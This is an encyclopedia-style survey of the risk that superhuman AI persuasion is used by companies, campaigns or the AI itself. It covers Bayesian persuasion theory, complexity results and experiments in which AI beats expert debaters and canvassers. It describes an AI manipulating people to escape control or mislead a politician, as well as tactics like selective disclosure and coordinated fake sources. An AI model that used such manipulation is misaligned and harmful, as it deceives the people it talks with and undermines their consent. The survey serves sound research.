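# Superintelligent AI as a persuasive agent for companies and political actors

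## The scenario and where it came from

A persuasive AI agent is a computer system that talks with people to change what they believe or do, on behalf of whoever deploys it. Advertisers and political campaigns already use AI for parts of this job, such as drafting messages and choosing who sees them. In the scenario of a superintelligent persuader, one system does the whole job far better than any human advertiser, canvasser or press officer could.

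Suppose a car manufacturer hires such a system to launch a new model. The system talks with several million people at once, each in a separate conversation. For each person, it has a record of earlier chats, a fair estimate of their income, and a note of why they decided against a purchase last spring. When one person asks about batteries, the system patiently explains how they wear. When another mentions a new baby, it shares the crash-test results but doesn't mention that the boot is too small for a pram. Every conversation also provides data on which arguments work with which kind of buyer. The client could also be a political party three weeks before an election, a ministry that wants public support for a war, or the company that built the system and would prefer lighter regulation.

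### Terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether through honest argument or a confidence trick. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, so that they cannot weigh the reasons for themselves. Jones and Bergen (2024) make a similar distinction in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models (the technology behind chatbots). On their account, people persuaded by open argument understand how and why their view changed and stand by the new one, while people who were manipulated look back and cannot make sense of their own motives. Jones and Bergen concede that there may often be no clear line between the two, for instance when a persuader uses only true facts but picks them selectively. The car agent that keeps quiet about the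 boot is an example of such selection.

The principal is the person or organisation whose goals an AI agent serves, such as a manufacturer, party, ministry or developer. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superpersuasion is the narrower ability to persuade far better than the most skilled humans. A system that beats professional canvassers by a few points does not qualify. An AI might be superpersuasive without being superintelligent, for example if it were mediocre at physics. It is also conceivable that a superintelligence would persuade only a little better than a good human persuader, because people are hard to persuade however clever the speaker is.

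An AI that persuades for a client differs from one that persuades for its own ends. The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes the second kind, a politician's trusted AI adviser that slowly and falsely convinces the politician that a longtime human aide is disloyal. Jones and Bergen use "misuse" for harm that people cause deliberately with AI tools, and "misalignment" for harm that the user does not intend. The client scenario is closer to misuse, but the label fits badly in many cases, because an advertiser who hires a persuasive agent may break no law and wish nobody ill.

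### How the idea developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early form of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), although the AI he described had no client. The sixth chapter sets out six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would allow the AI to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so outselling the best salesperson alive would fall well short.

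A later paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), considers how such a skill could affect everyday institutions, rather than its use in a takeover. A passage headed "Undermining" names legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability as principles that advanced AI could weaken. Persuasion matters here because many acts that would be wrong or illegal without a person's consent are unobjectionable with it, and the same holds between companies and between states. A "super-persuader" would be an AI that could use skilful argument and rhetoric to bring almost any person or group to almost any position, or get them to accept almost any deal, provided that they had no comparable AI on their own side. If someone built one, a signature on a contract would be little evidence that the contract was fair to the signatory. The paper concludes that consent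 could no longer be the main moral and legal justification for such transactions, and that people would need protections like those the law gives to children and to adults with cognitive impairments. One possibility it raises is to treat consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal.

The passage's next argument, about political participation, doesn't involve persuasion. A superintelligence might know more than the whole electorate and might infer what people want without asking them, in which case voting would lose two of its practical justifications. Bostrom and colleagues don't extend the consent argument to elections, but it seems to apply there too. If a super-persuader can obtain agreement to almost any deal, it can presumably obtain votes for almost any candidate, and the result would reflect who hired the persuader more than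 what voters wanted. Bostrom and colleagues assume superintelligence in order to work out what would follow, and they don't argue that a super-persuader is possible.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) proposes three tests of an AI's ability to persuade. In the hardest, a person is told that they are about to talk with an AI avatar, that it can fabricate realistic images and video, and that it may be lying to them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The system counts as a highly competent persuader if there is about an even chance that they come away trusting it above their other sources of information, and still do so for the next few days. A weaker test is whether a companion chatbot, after some months, influences a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would, but with someone else choosing the opinions. The third is whether an assistant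 proves so reliable on everyday matters, where users can check the answers, that they start to defer to it on matters where they can't.

Barnes thinks such systems are feasible mainly because persuasion is a short task with cheap feedback, which suits machine learning. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys five million hours of people's time, or thirty million ten-minute chats after which each person reports what they now think. Jones and Bergen make a similar point about the pace and scale of feedback, citing Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 writing. Barnes also gives an evolutionary argument against feasibility. Ancestors whom untrustworthy strangers could easily manipulate would have fared badly, so we should not expect to find many simple tricks that work on their descendants. Deliberate searches for such tricks, including the American programme MKUltra, had little success, although Barnes suspects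 that MKUltra was not well-run research.

The essay gives a 15% chance that the hardest test would become passable at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and 30% each for the companion and assistant tests. Barnes calls these "very made-up numbers", and they date from the time of GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. The tests have held up better than the estimates because they concern lasting trust in a source, and a company or political actor with that kind of trust would not need to win each argument separately.

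*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the clearest commercial version of the scenario. A celebrity who endorses a product makes one advertisement for everyone, because no company can film hundreds of personal versions, but a chatbot can tailor its pitch to each user. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user asking a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and being told about a restaurant that pays for "airtime". In the political version, the virtual partner asks what the user thought of last night's debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates. They expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has money, personal data and AI expertise, and towards actors not bound by regulation. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. The definition leaves out intent because a chatbot can change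 people's beliefs without anyone intending it to.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that humans might be "easily persuadable by powerful AIs (or other humans wielding such AIs)", which covers both an AI pursuing its own ends and an AI working for a client. They list this among several ways minds could become easier to modify, with or without consent, and suggest limiting people's exposure to extreme persuasion. They present the claim as a tentative proposition and do not defend it.

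Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger public. In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he forecast that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". If the forecast is right, societies would face superpersuasion while AI was still unremarkable in other respects, and before a superintelligence could help them cope with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) judged that events had proved the forecast right, and pointed to the danger of "understanding" as a business model. That judgment seems too generous, because a chatbot can hold people's attention by seeming to understand them without being more persuasive than a skilled human.

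By then, Altman's own worry had changed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman described a model that talks with the whole world, learns from it, and subtly convinces people of something although nobody intended it to. In this scenario, no client directs the persuasion and the model isn't scheming. Cowen was less worried, replying that in his experience as a professor, people are "pretty hard to persuade".

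### How little ordinary persuasion achieves

A good deal of evidence supports Cowen, at least for politics. The best comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 such experiments and found that the average effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own with a national door-to-door canvassing operation in 2015 and 2016, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and the average effect was again zero. Their best guess for online and television advertising is also zero, but it is based on less evidence.

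The design of the experiments rules out the common explanation that campaigns do move people but the two sides cancel each other out. The opposing campaign does not know which voters the researchers have assigned to receive a visit, so it cannot target its response at them alone. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by election day voters have already heard most of what they care to remember, and the party label on the ballot determines how nearly all of them vote. Consistent with this, campaigns that reach voters many months ahead and measure the result at once often find an effect, but it fades before the vote. The same methods used close to election day usually fail to produce even a brief shift.

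Campaign contact does persuade voters in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice. It also seems to work in some general elections when a campaign puts unusual effort into finding the few voters who are open to it. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman report that the canvassing organisation used early experiments to decide whom to visit. In one state, they report, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition.

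Other evidence points to effects of a similar size or smaller. Barnes found studies in which propaganda or misinformation shifted vote shares by one or two percentage points, mostly after a few minutes of television a week. Barnes also noted that only about 5% of Americans changed their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that traditional campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter.

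Spending on advertising is still large. Burtell and Woodside put it at more than $700 billion worldwide in 2021, roughly 0.75% of world output, and put political advertising before the 2020 American election at more than $14 billion. These sums do not prove that advertising works well, since a company may advertise mainly because its rivals do. The political null result also does not necessarily apply to shopping. A person choosing between two brands of headphones has no party loyalty to guide the choice and has probably not followed months of news coverage about them. In those respects the choice is more like voting on a ballot measure than in a presidential election, so a persuader would probably have more influence.

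### The argument in four premises

Superpersuasion would matter in the way these texts suggest only if it is attainable, a company or political actor can direct it, it reaches an audience, and defences lag behind it. Any one of these conditions could fail while the other three held, and different evidence bears on each.

The campaign experiments leave open whether the capability is attainable. Perhaps nobody can talk people out of settled choices, or perhaps a few minutes with a volunteer or an identical leaflet for every household is just a weak treatment. Kalla and Broockman leave open that campaigns could develop more effective messages. Barnes leans towards the second explanation and argues that personal conversation time is the scarce ingredient, since friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than any advertisement does. AI can provide that time at little expense.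 The most direct evidence comes from contests between AI and human professionals, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now wins them. Superpersuasion requires more than winning these contests, so one would also want to know whether the lead keeps growing as models improve, whether the effects last for months, and whether there is a limit in principle to what a careful listener would accept from a speaker with known interests.

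The early texts discuss control by a principal less than any other premise. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will eventually be able to shape and inspect an AI's motivations well enough to give principals highly aligned agents. At present a business directs a chatbot mostly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Researchers can test this control by instructing a chatbot to favour certain products, then checking whether it complies and whether it discloses this when a customer asks. They can also check whether a chatbot's answers drift towards the opinions of the company that owns it. The premise would fail if models reliably refused such work, or did it so clumsily that users noticed. It would also fail if the influence served nobody in particular. Barnes warns that training on naive customer feedback tends to produce systems that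 tell people what they want to hear, and such flattery may please the customer without helping any advertiser.

In 2025, the scenario's weakest point seemed to be reach, the share of a population that has the persuasive conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* notes that a voter must receive a political message before accepting it. It estimates that persuasion by chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per voter, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. That saving of a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign, but not revolutionary. The paper concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because exposure was hard to scale, and that the risk would rise as more people used them.

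The number of votes an AI canvasser gains depends heavily on how many voters talk to it. Suppose it gains five votes per hundred conversations in an electorate of ten million. The client gains 5,000 votes if 1% of voters talk to it and 200,000 if 40% do, with no improvement in the AI's skill. A campaign that has to persuade strangers to start a conversation will probably stay near the low figure. A company whose assistant people already consult every day starts near the high one. Altman told Cowen in October 2025 that about a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week. The relevant evidence is how many people use such assistants, what advertisers can buy inside them, and how many voters respond when a campaign invites them to talk.

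Bostrom and colleagues define a super-persuader by its effect on people "unaided by similarly powerful AI". If everyone had an equally capable adviser, much of the persuader's advantage might disappear. Jones and Bergen mention a related possibility, that AI-written messages for both sides of a question would cancel out. This is more plausible when both sides have funding. Rival car makers can answer each other's agents, but hardly anyone pays to persuade people that they do not need a new car. Equal access also leaves the suppliers in a strong position, because two opposing campaigns and a voter seeking protection from them may all depend on AI from the same developer.

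Burtell and Woodside considered four responses (prohibition, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies) and thought that none would be completely effective. This was a prediction, and parts of it can be tested. Experiments can show whether a label or warning reduces the effect of a persuasive chatbot, and whether people notice when a machine is trying to persuade them. Records show how quickly regulators act once they know of a case.

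## What a perfect persuader could do to a rational listener

Contests with human professionals can show that an AI persuades better than they do, but not how much better it could get. Economists have partly answered that question by working out the most that any persuader, however intelligent, can achieve with a listener who reasons correctly and knows how the persuader chooses what to tell her. This limit depends on how likely she thought the claim was at first and how sure she has to be before she acts.

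Such a listener follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. She starts with a prior, her estimate of how likely the claim is before she hears the evidence, and ends with a posterior, her estimate afterwards:

posterior = prior × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of this evidence)

Evidence raises a rational listener's estimate that a claim is true only if that evidence is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If a car dealer praises every car, the dealer's praise for a particular car gives her no information about its quality.

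### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if, after hearing the prosecutor's findings, she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly and in full, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. The judge knows what he chose and why.

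If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, since innocence is likelier than guilt. If he designs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He does better with one that sometimes errs in his favour. Suppose that it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for a fraction q of the innocent ones. After a "guilty" report, the judge's posterior is

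0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q)

The prosecutor wants q as high as possible without pushing this figure below 0.5. This means 0.7q can be at most 0.3, so the best q is 3/7. The judge then convicts with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

In a hundred cases, the investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 people are innocent, and at even odds she convicts them all. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, but the assumption would be unnecessary if the investigation reported "guilty" for slightly less than 3/7 of innocent defendants.) The prosecutor has no reason to let any guilty defendant draw an "innocent" report, because he would lose that conviction and his "guilty" reports would be less credible. The judge gets 70 of the hundred verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted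 everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

His one constraint is that the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior. Here she ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to her prior of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0). If she could expect an investigation to leave her more convinced on average, she ought to be more convinced already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit, so for any spread of posteriors with that average, some investigation produces it.

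If a listener acts only when her posterior reaches some threshold, the share of cases in which she acts cannot exceed her prior divided by that threshold. This is because her average posterior must equal her prior, and the cases in which she acts contribute at least their share times the threshold to that average. With a prior of 0.3, a judge who demands a posterior of 0.9 will convict in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, of cases. To reach even that rate, the prosecutor can let his investigation wrongly implicate only one in 21 innocent defendants.

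An honest persuader who discloses everything persuades her exactly as often as the claim is true. A perfect persuader can raise that rate by a factor of at most one divided by the threshold. The last two rows of the table use invented figures for a shopper and a voter.

| Listener | Prior | Threshold | Acts under full disclosure | Acts with a perfect persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.30 | 0.50 | 30% | 60% |
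| A stricter judge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 30% | 33% |
| A shopper offered a cheap gadget that might be very useful | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5% | 50% |
| A party loyalist asked to switch sides | 0.02 | 0.50 | 2% | 4% |

Superhuman skill can therefore add the most where people act on a modest chance of a benefit, as with an impulse purchase or a free trial, and little where they demand near-certainty or start out almost sure of the opposite. This fits Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, in which campaigns moved voters on ballot measures but not in general elections, although party loyalty alone could explain that result.

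Kamenica (2019) explains in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that if the facts and the options stay the same and nobody is in a hurry, a long sequence of messages can achieve no more than one well-designed message. Permission to lie or withhold information does not increase the persuader's maximum gain either. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication gives him a larger gain than designing an investigation and honestly reporting its results, because a listener who knows that he may be lying discounts what he tells her.

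The prosecutor's advantage also depends on the verdict being all or nothing, as votes and purchases mostly are. If the judge instead set a sentence of ten years multiplied by her posterior probability of guilt, the average sentence would be three years under every investigation, so he would gain nothing by designing one.

### Rival persuaders

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer to the same trial. A defence lawyer acting alone would investigate nothing, and the judge would acquit everyone. When both lawyers can investigate, the only stable outcome is that the judge learns the whole truth, and convictions fall from 60% back to 30%. Under the prosecutor's scheme, the defence can order another test on the 60 defendants reported as guilty and clear the 30 innocent ones. As long as the judge has doubts, a further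 test benefits the defence if she leans towards conviction and the prosecution if she leans towards acquittal, so testing stops only when she is certain.

The result weakens when the rivals share some interests. In another example from the paper, two firms sell competing products, and either both products are bad, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. The firms have opposing interests in whether the consumer believes the second product is better, so she learns for certain whether it is. But both want her to think the products are good, so she may never learn whether she should buy either of them. AI agents working for rival car makers would be in the same position, since none of them has a reason to tell a buyer that she doesn't need a new car.

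Competition also helps the listener less when one side holds evidence that the other cannot get. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and identifies the condition under which it reliably helps. Roughly, each persuader must be able to add any missing information on his own. If only the manufacturer has the repair data, a rival's agent cannot disclose them, however clever it is. The courtroom result also assumes that the judge can absorb everything without effort, so that neither lawyer can hide the other's evidence among useless messages. I expect this assumption to fail first, because AI makes such messages very easy to produce.

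Several other results bear on a person choosing among AI assistants. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) covers a listener who chooses one persuader to deal with. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the listener keeps all the benefit of the information, whereas the judge facing a lone prosecutor kept none. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each seller discloses more as the number of competing sellers grows, and discloses everything in the limit. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) found that listeners followed a single sender's tilted evidence much as the theory predicts, and that two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

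Personal data can undo this protection. Kamenica describes work by Board and Lu on a buyer who visits sellers of the same product one after another. If each seller can see what the buyer already believes, for instance through browser cookies, and can match its evidence to what the others have shown, each one reveals only what a monopolist would. If the sellers can do neither, and visiting another one takes almost no effort, the buyer learns the full truth. An AI agent with a record of someone's earlier chats would be more like the sellers who can see the buyer's beliefs.

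### Why good arguments are hard to find and easy to accept

The prosecutor in the model finds his best strategy with simple algebra, but real persuaders have to search for theirs, which may take a long time. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats this search as a problem in computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems need. The persuader has a set of facts and can disclose any selection of them. The problem is to determine whether some selection would raise the listener's belief in a claim to a given threshold.

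Wojtowicz argues that informational persuasion is both NP-hard and in NP, so a persuasive selection of information is hard to find but easy to check once somebody supplies it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem. Wojtowicz compares persuasion with mathematics, where following a proof is far easier than discovering one.

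A used car can serve as a small example. Suppose a buyer considers twelve histories of the car equally likely. Six make it a good purchase and six a bad one, and she will buy at a posterior of 60%. The dealer knows three true facts, and each rules out some of the histories:

- No garage serviced the car for two years. This rules out three good histories, in which a careful owner drove it at home, and two bad ones.
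- The owner was abroad for those two years. This rules out the same three good histories and two different bad ones.
- The car has had a respray. This rules out two more good histories and one more bad one.

| Facts disclosed | Good histories left | Bad histories left | Buyer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Service gap | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Owner abroad | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Respray | 4 | 5 | 44% |
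| Service gap and owner abroad | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Service gap and respray | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Owner abroad and respray | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Only one selection of facts sells the car. A dealer who tried the facts one at a time would disclose none of them, because each alone puts the buyer off. But the first two make sense together: nobody serviced the car because nobody was driving it. The dealer had to consider eight selections to find this argument, while the buyer can check it by counting five histories. With thirty facts, the dealer would have more than a billion selections to consider, and each further fact would double the number.

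Wojtowicz's original proof contains an error. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, points out that it uses a threshold of 1, meaning that the listener must become certain, and that this case is easy. True facts can only rule possibilities out, so if any selection of facts makes the listener certain, disclosing all of them does too, and the persuader need only check that one selection. Grastien then proves that the general problem is NP-hard after all. His proof starts from "exact cover", a known hard problem in which one must choose sets from a collection so that every item appears in exactly one of them. He builds a persuasion problem in which each fact rules out some unfavourable possibilities but also some favourable ones. One unfavourable possibility remains whatever the persuader discloses, so the listener can never become certain. The persuader reaches the threshold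 only by choosing facts that rule out each of the other unfavourable possibilities exactly once, so a fast way to solve the persuasion problem would also solve exact cover quickly.

NP-hardness is weak protection against an AI persuader, since it describes the worst cases. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often simple. If the facts are separate measurements and the claim is about their average, the persuader can report the most favourable ones. Wojtowicz suggests that the difficulty of harder searches helps explain why law, advertising and public relations have employed so many skilled people. Listeners with different background beliefs need different selections of facts, and while a law firm can pay for a hard search to persuade one jury, a dealer could not pay for a separate one for each of a million customers. Cheap computation would therefore matter most for tailored persuasion.

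Doubling the computing power lets an exhaustive search cover only one more fact, so most of the gain would have to come from better shortcuts. More computing power also can't find a persuasive selection of facts if none exists. If the buyer had required 70%, none of the eight selections would have persuaded her to buy the car.

However, her quick check confirms only that the facts she heard support the conclusion. It does not uncover the respray. Wojtowicz's listener updates on the facts she hears without asking why the persuader picked them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the evidence came about, and the ceiling of prior divided by threshold protects only listeners who know this.

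### Listeners who misjudge the persuader

Without that knowledge, the ceiling can fail completely. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new pill works. A trial of a working pill succeeds 80% of the time, and a trial of a useless one succeeds 5% of the time by luck. If she hears of one successful trial and believes it was the only one, her posterior is about 87%. If she needs to be that confident to buy, the ceiling on how often the seller can persuade her should be 34%. But a seller who quietly runs twenty trials and mentions only one success will get at least one success for 64% of useless pills and practically all working ones, so he persuades her about 75% of the time. Had she known about the twenty trials, the same news would have raised her posterior only to 40%.

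Misjudging how sources are related has a similar effect. Kamenica cites work by Levy and colleagues on a listener who treats several news outlets as independent although one owner coordinates them. The owner can push the listener's beliefs further than Bayes' rule would otherwise allow. One AI system writing under many names could presumably do the same.

Some persuasion falls outside the model. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's setup, the persuader cannot change what the listener wants or stands to gain, so the limit on persuasion does not apply to a companion chatbot that turns cold when its user disagrees. The model also requires a complete list of the ways the world might be. Tadepalli, whose forum post *Bayesian persuasion* applies the model to persuasive AI, expects that drawing up such a list would be practically impossible in most cases. If a persuader raises a possibility that the listener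 had never considered, the listener has no prior for it, and the formula cannot be applied.

Psychological research suggests that ordinary listeners do informally some of what the judge does by calculation. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises his case that most propaganda, advertising and missionary campaigns have failed because people distrust new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. Maynard connects this with "epistemic vigilance", a theory from Dan Sperber and colleagues that people look for reasons to doubt a claim while they are still taking it in. According to the theory, they consider whether the speaker is competent, means well and has been reliable before, and they notice hesitation and contradictions.

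Maynard accepts this account and argues that AI may get past such defences without deceiving anyone. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, and patient attention to someone else's problem suggests goodwill because it takes time. A chatbot can easily produce both, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really has them, but they don't indicate what they would in a human. People may still find them hard to ignore. Maynard cites experiments in which fluent wording made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the correct answer, and in which warnings did not remove the effect.

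Vigilance means looking for reasons to doubt a claim, and people accept the claim by default when they find none. A salesman's commission is an obvious reason for doubt, but an assistant answering a question seems to have nothing to sell. Users may also rely on the chatbot to do the checking, by asking it whether an argument is sound or a source is trustworthy. Barnes also expected training on customer feedback to produce flattery, and people sometimes prefer well-written flattery to a correct answer.

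Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly, and limits it to AI that its makers intend to be helpful. The paper does not cover deliberate manipulation, but its argument seems to apply more strongly when the AI works for a client. The chatbot still earns no commission, and the user may not know about the company whose interest ought to put her on guard. Like the pill buyer, she would mistake a sales strategy for disinterested advice.

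Mercier's evidence doesn't settle whether that would work, because it comes mainly from mass campaigns, whose audiences could usually tell that someone was trying to persuade them. It does give a reason to expect that people will adapt. As Maynard notes, much of our suspicion is learned, and the public became warier of advertising over the twentieth century. He expects the effect to be weaker for people who have been warned, know the subject well, compare several sources, or know they are making an important decision. Someone buying a car will often meet two or three of these conditions, but someone who asks an assistant a passing question about a county council candidate may well meet none.

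## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Until 2025, experiments gave little reason to think that AI persuaded better than people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. AI's average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), too small to distinguish from zero. But results varied widely between studies, and so did the tests. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people only read a short text, without any conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues estimated the effects of model, format and topic together, conversation came out well ahead of single messages. That estimate is fragile, since it rests on twelve results and ranks GPT-3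 above its successor GPT-4.

In formal debates, AI performed about as well as good human competitors. *This House Debates AI* set Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth among the 21 contestants. However, the judges rated the debating, and a speaker can win a debate without changing anyone's mind.

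In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured what people did and paid the human persuaders to try hard. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued by chat for one of the answers, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9%. The gap was widest, at about ten points, when the persuader argued for the wrong answer. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute Claude's decline to people noticing that it was unreliable. The human persuaders were amateurs, so the study did not test how AI compares with people who persuade for a living.

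### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with one another rather than with human opponents. In the study, 19 models argued for 707 positions on British politics in conversations with 76,977 adults. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the average final agreement of people a chatbot tried to persuade and that of a comparison group.

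A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message from the same model. Model size made less of a difference. Ten times as much computation in the initial training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Post-training, the second stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large but with different post-training, were 3.5 points apart.

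The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open-source models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. A principal without the money to train a large model could therefore still have a fairly persuasive agent and avoid whatever restrictions the big developers impose.

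Giving the chatbot personal data about the listener added surprisingly little, 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent would succeed by knowing each customer intimately, but the data included only the person's initial opinion, a written explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with a year of someone's chats has much more. Any chatbot that answers objections is also already tailoring its case to the listener, even without personal data.

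The *Levers* study also compared instructions. The models moved people by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including deep canvassing, in which the canvasser asks sympathetic questions and invites people to reflect on their own experience. Successful chatbots shared a high claim density, meaning that they made many fact-checkable claims per conversation, whether or not the claims were true. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the study's conditions. Since AI can produce facts almost instantly, the researchers predicted that it could overtake even elite human persuaders.

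### The contests with experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They reported the results in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, which they later revised and retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The team came from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They preregistered all four experiments, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the data. In total, 6,923 people took part as listeners in 18,978 conversations.

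Three of the experiments measured opinions. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, averaged over three questions. Software then randomly assigned each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was human. They exchanged text messages for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, though they could leave after the second turn, and then rated the policy again. The control group shows how much ratings change just from chatting and answering the same questions twice.

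The debaters voted for the ten policies they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other persuaders had to use the same list. Each policy was stated with its drawbacks. One was that Britain should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money and leaves an unelected head of state. Another was that it should raise the pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late sixties.

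The researchers first recruited a representative sample of British online workers as human opponents for the AI. To find the best amateurs, they held a separate four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In each expert group, the four most persuasive people won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how their results compared with the AI's.

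| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
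| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | – | An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | about 13.9 |

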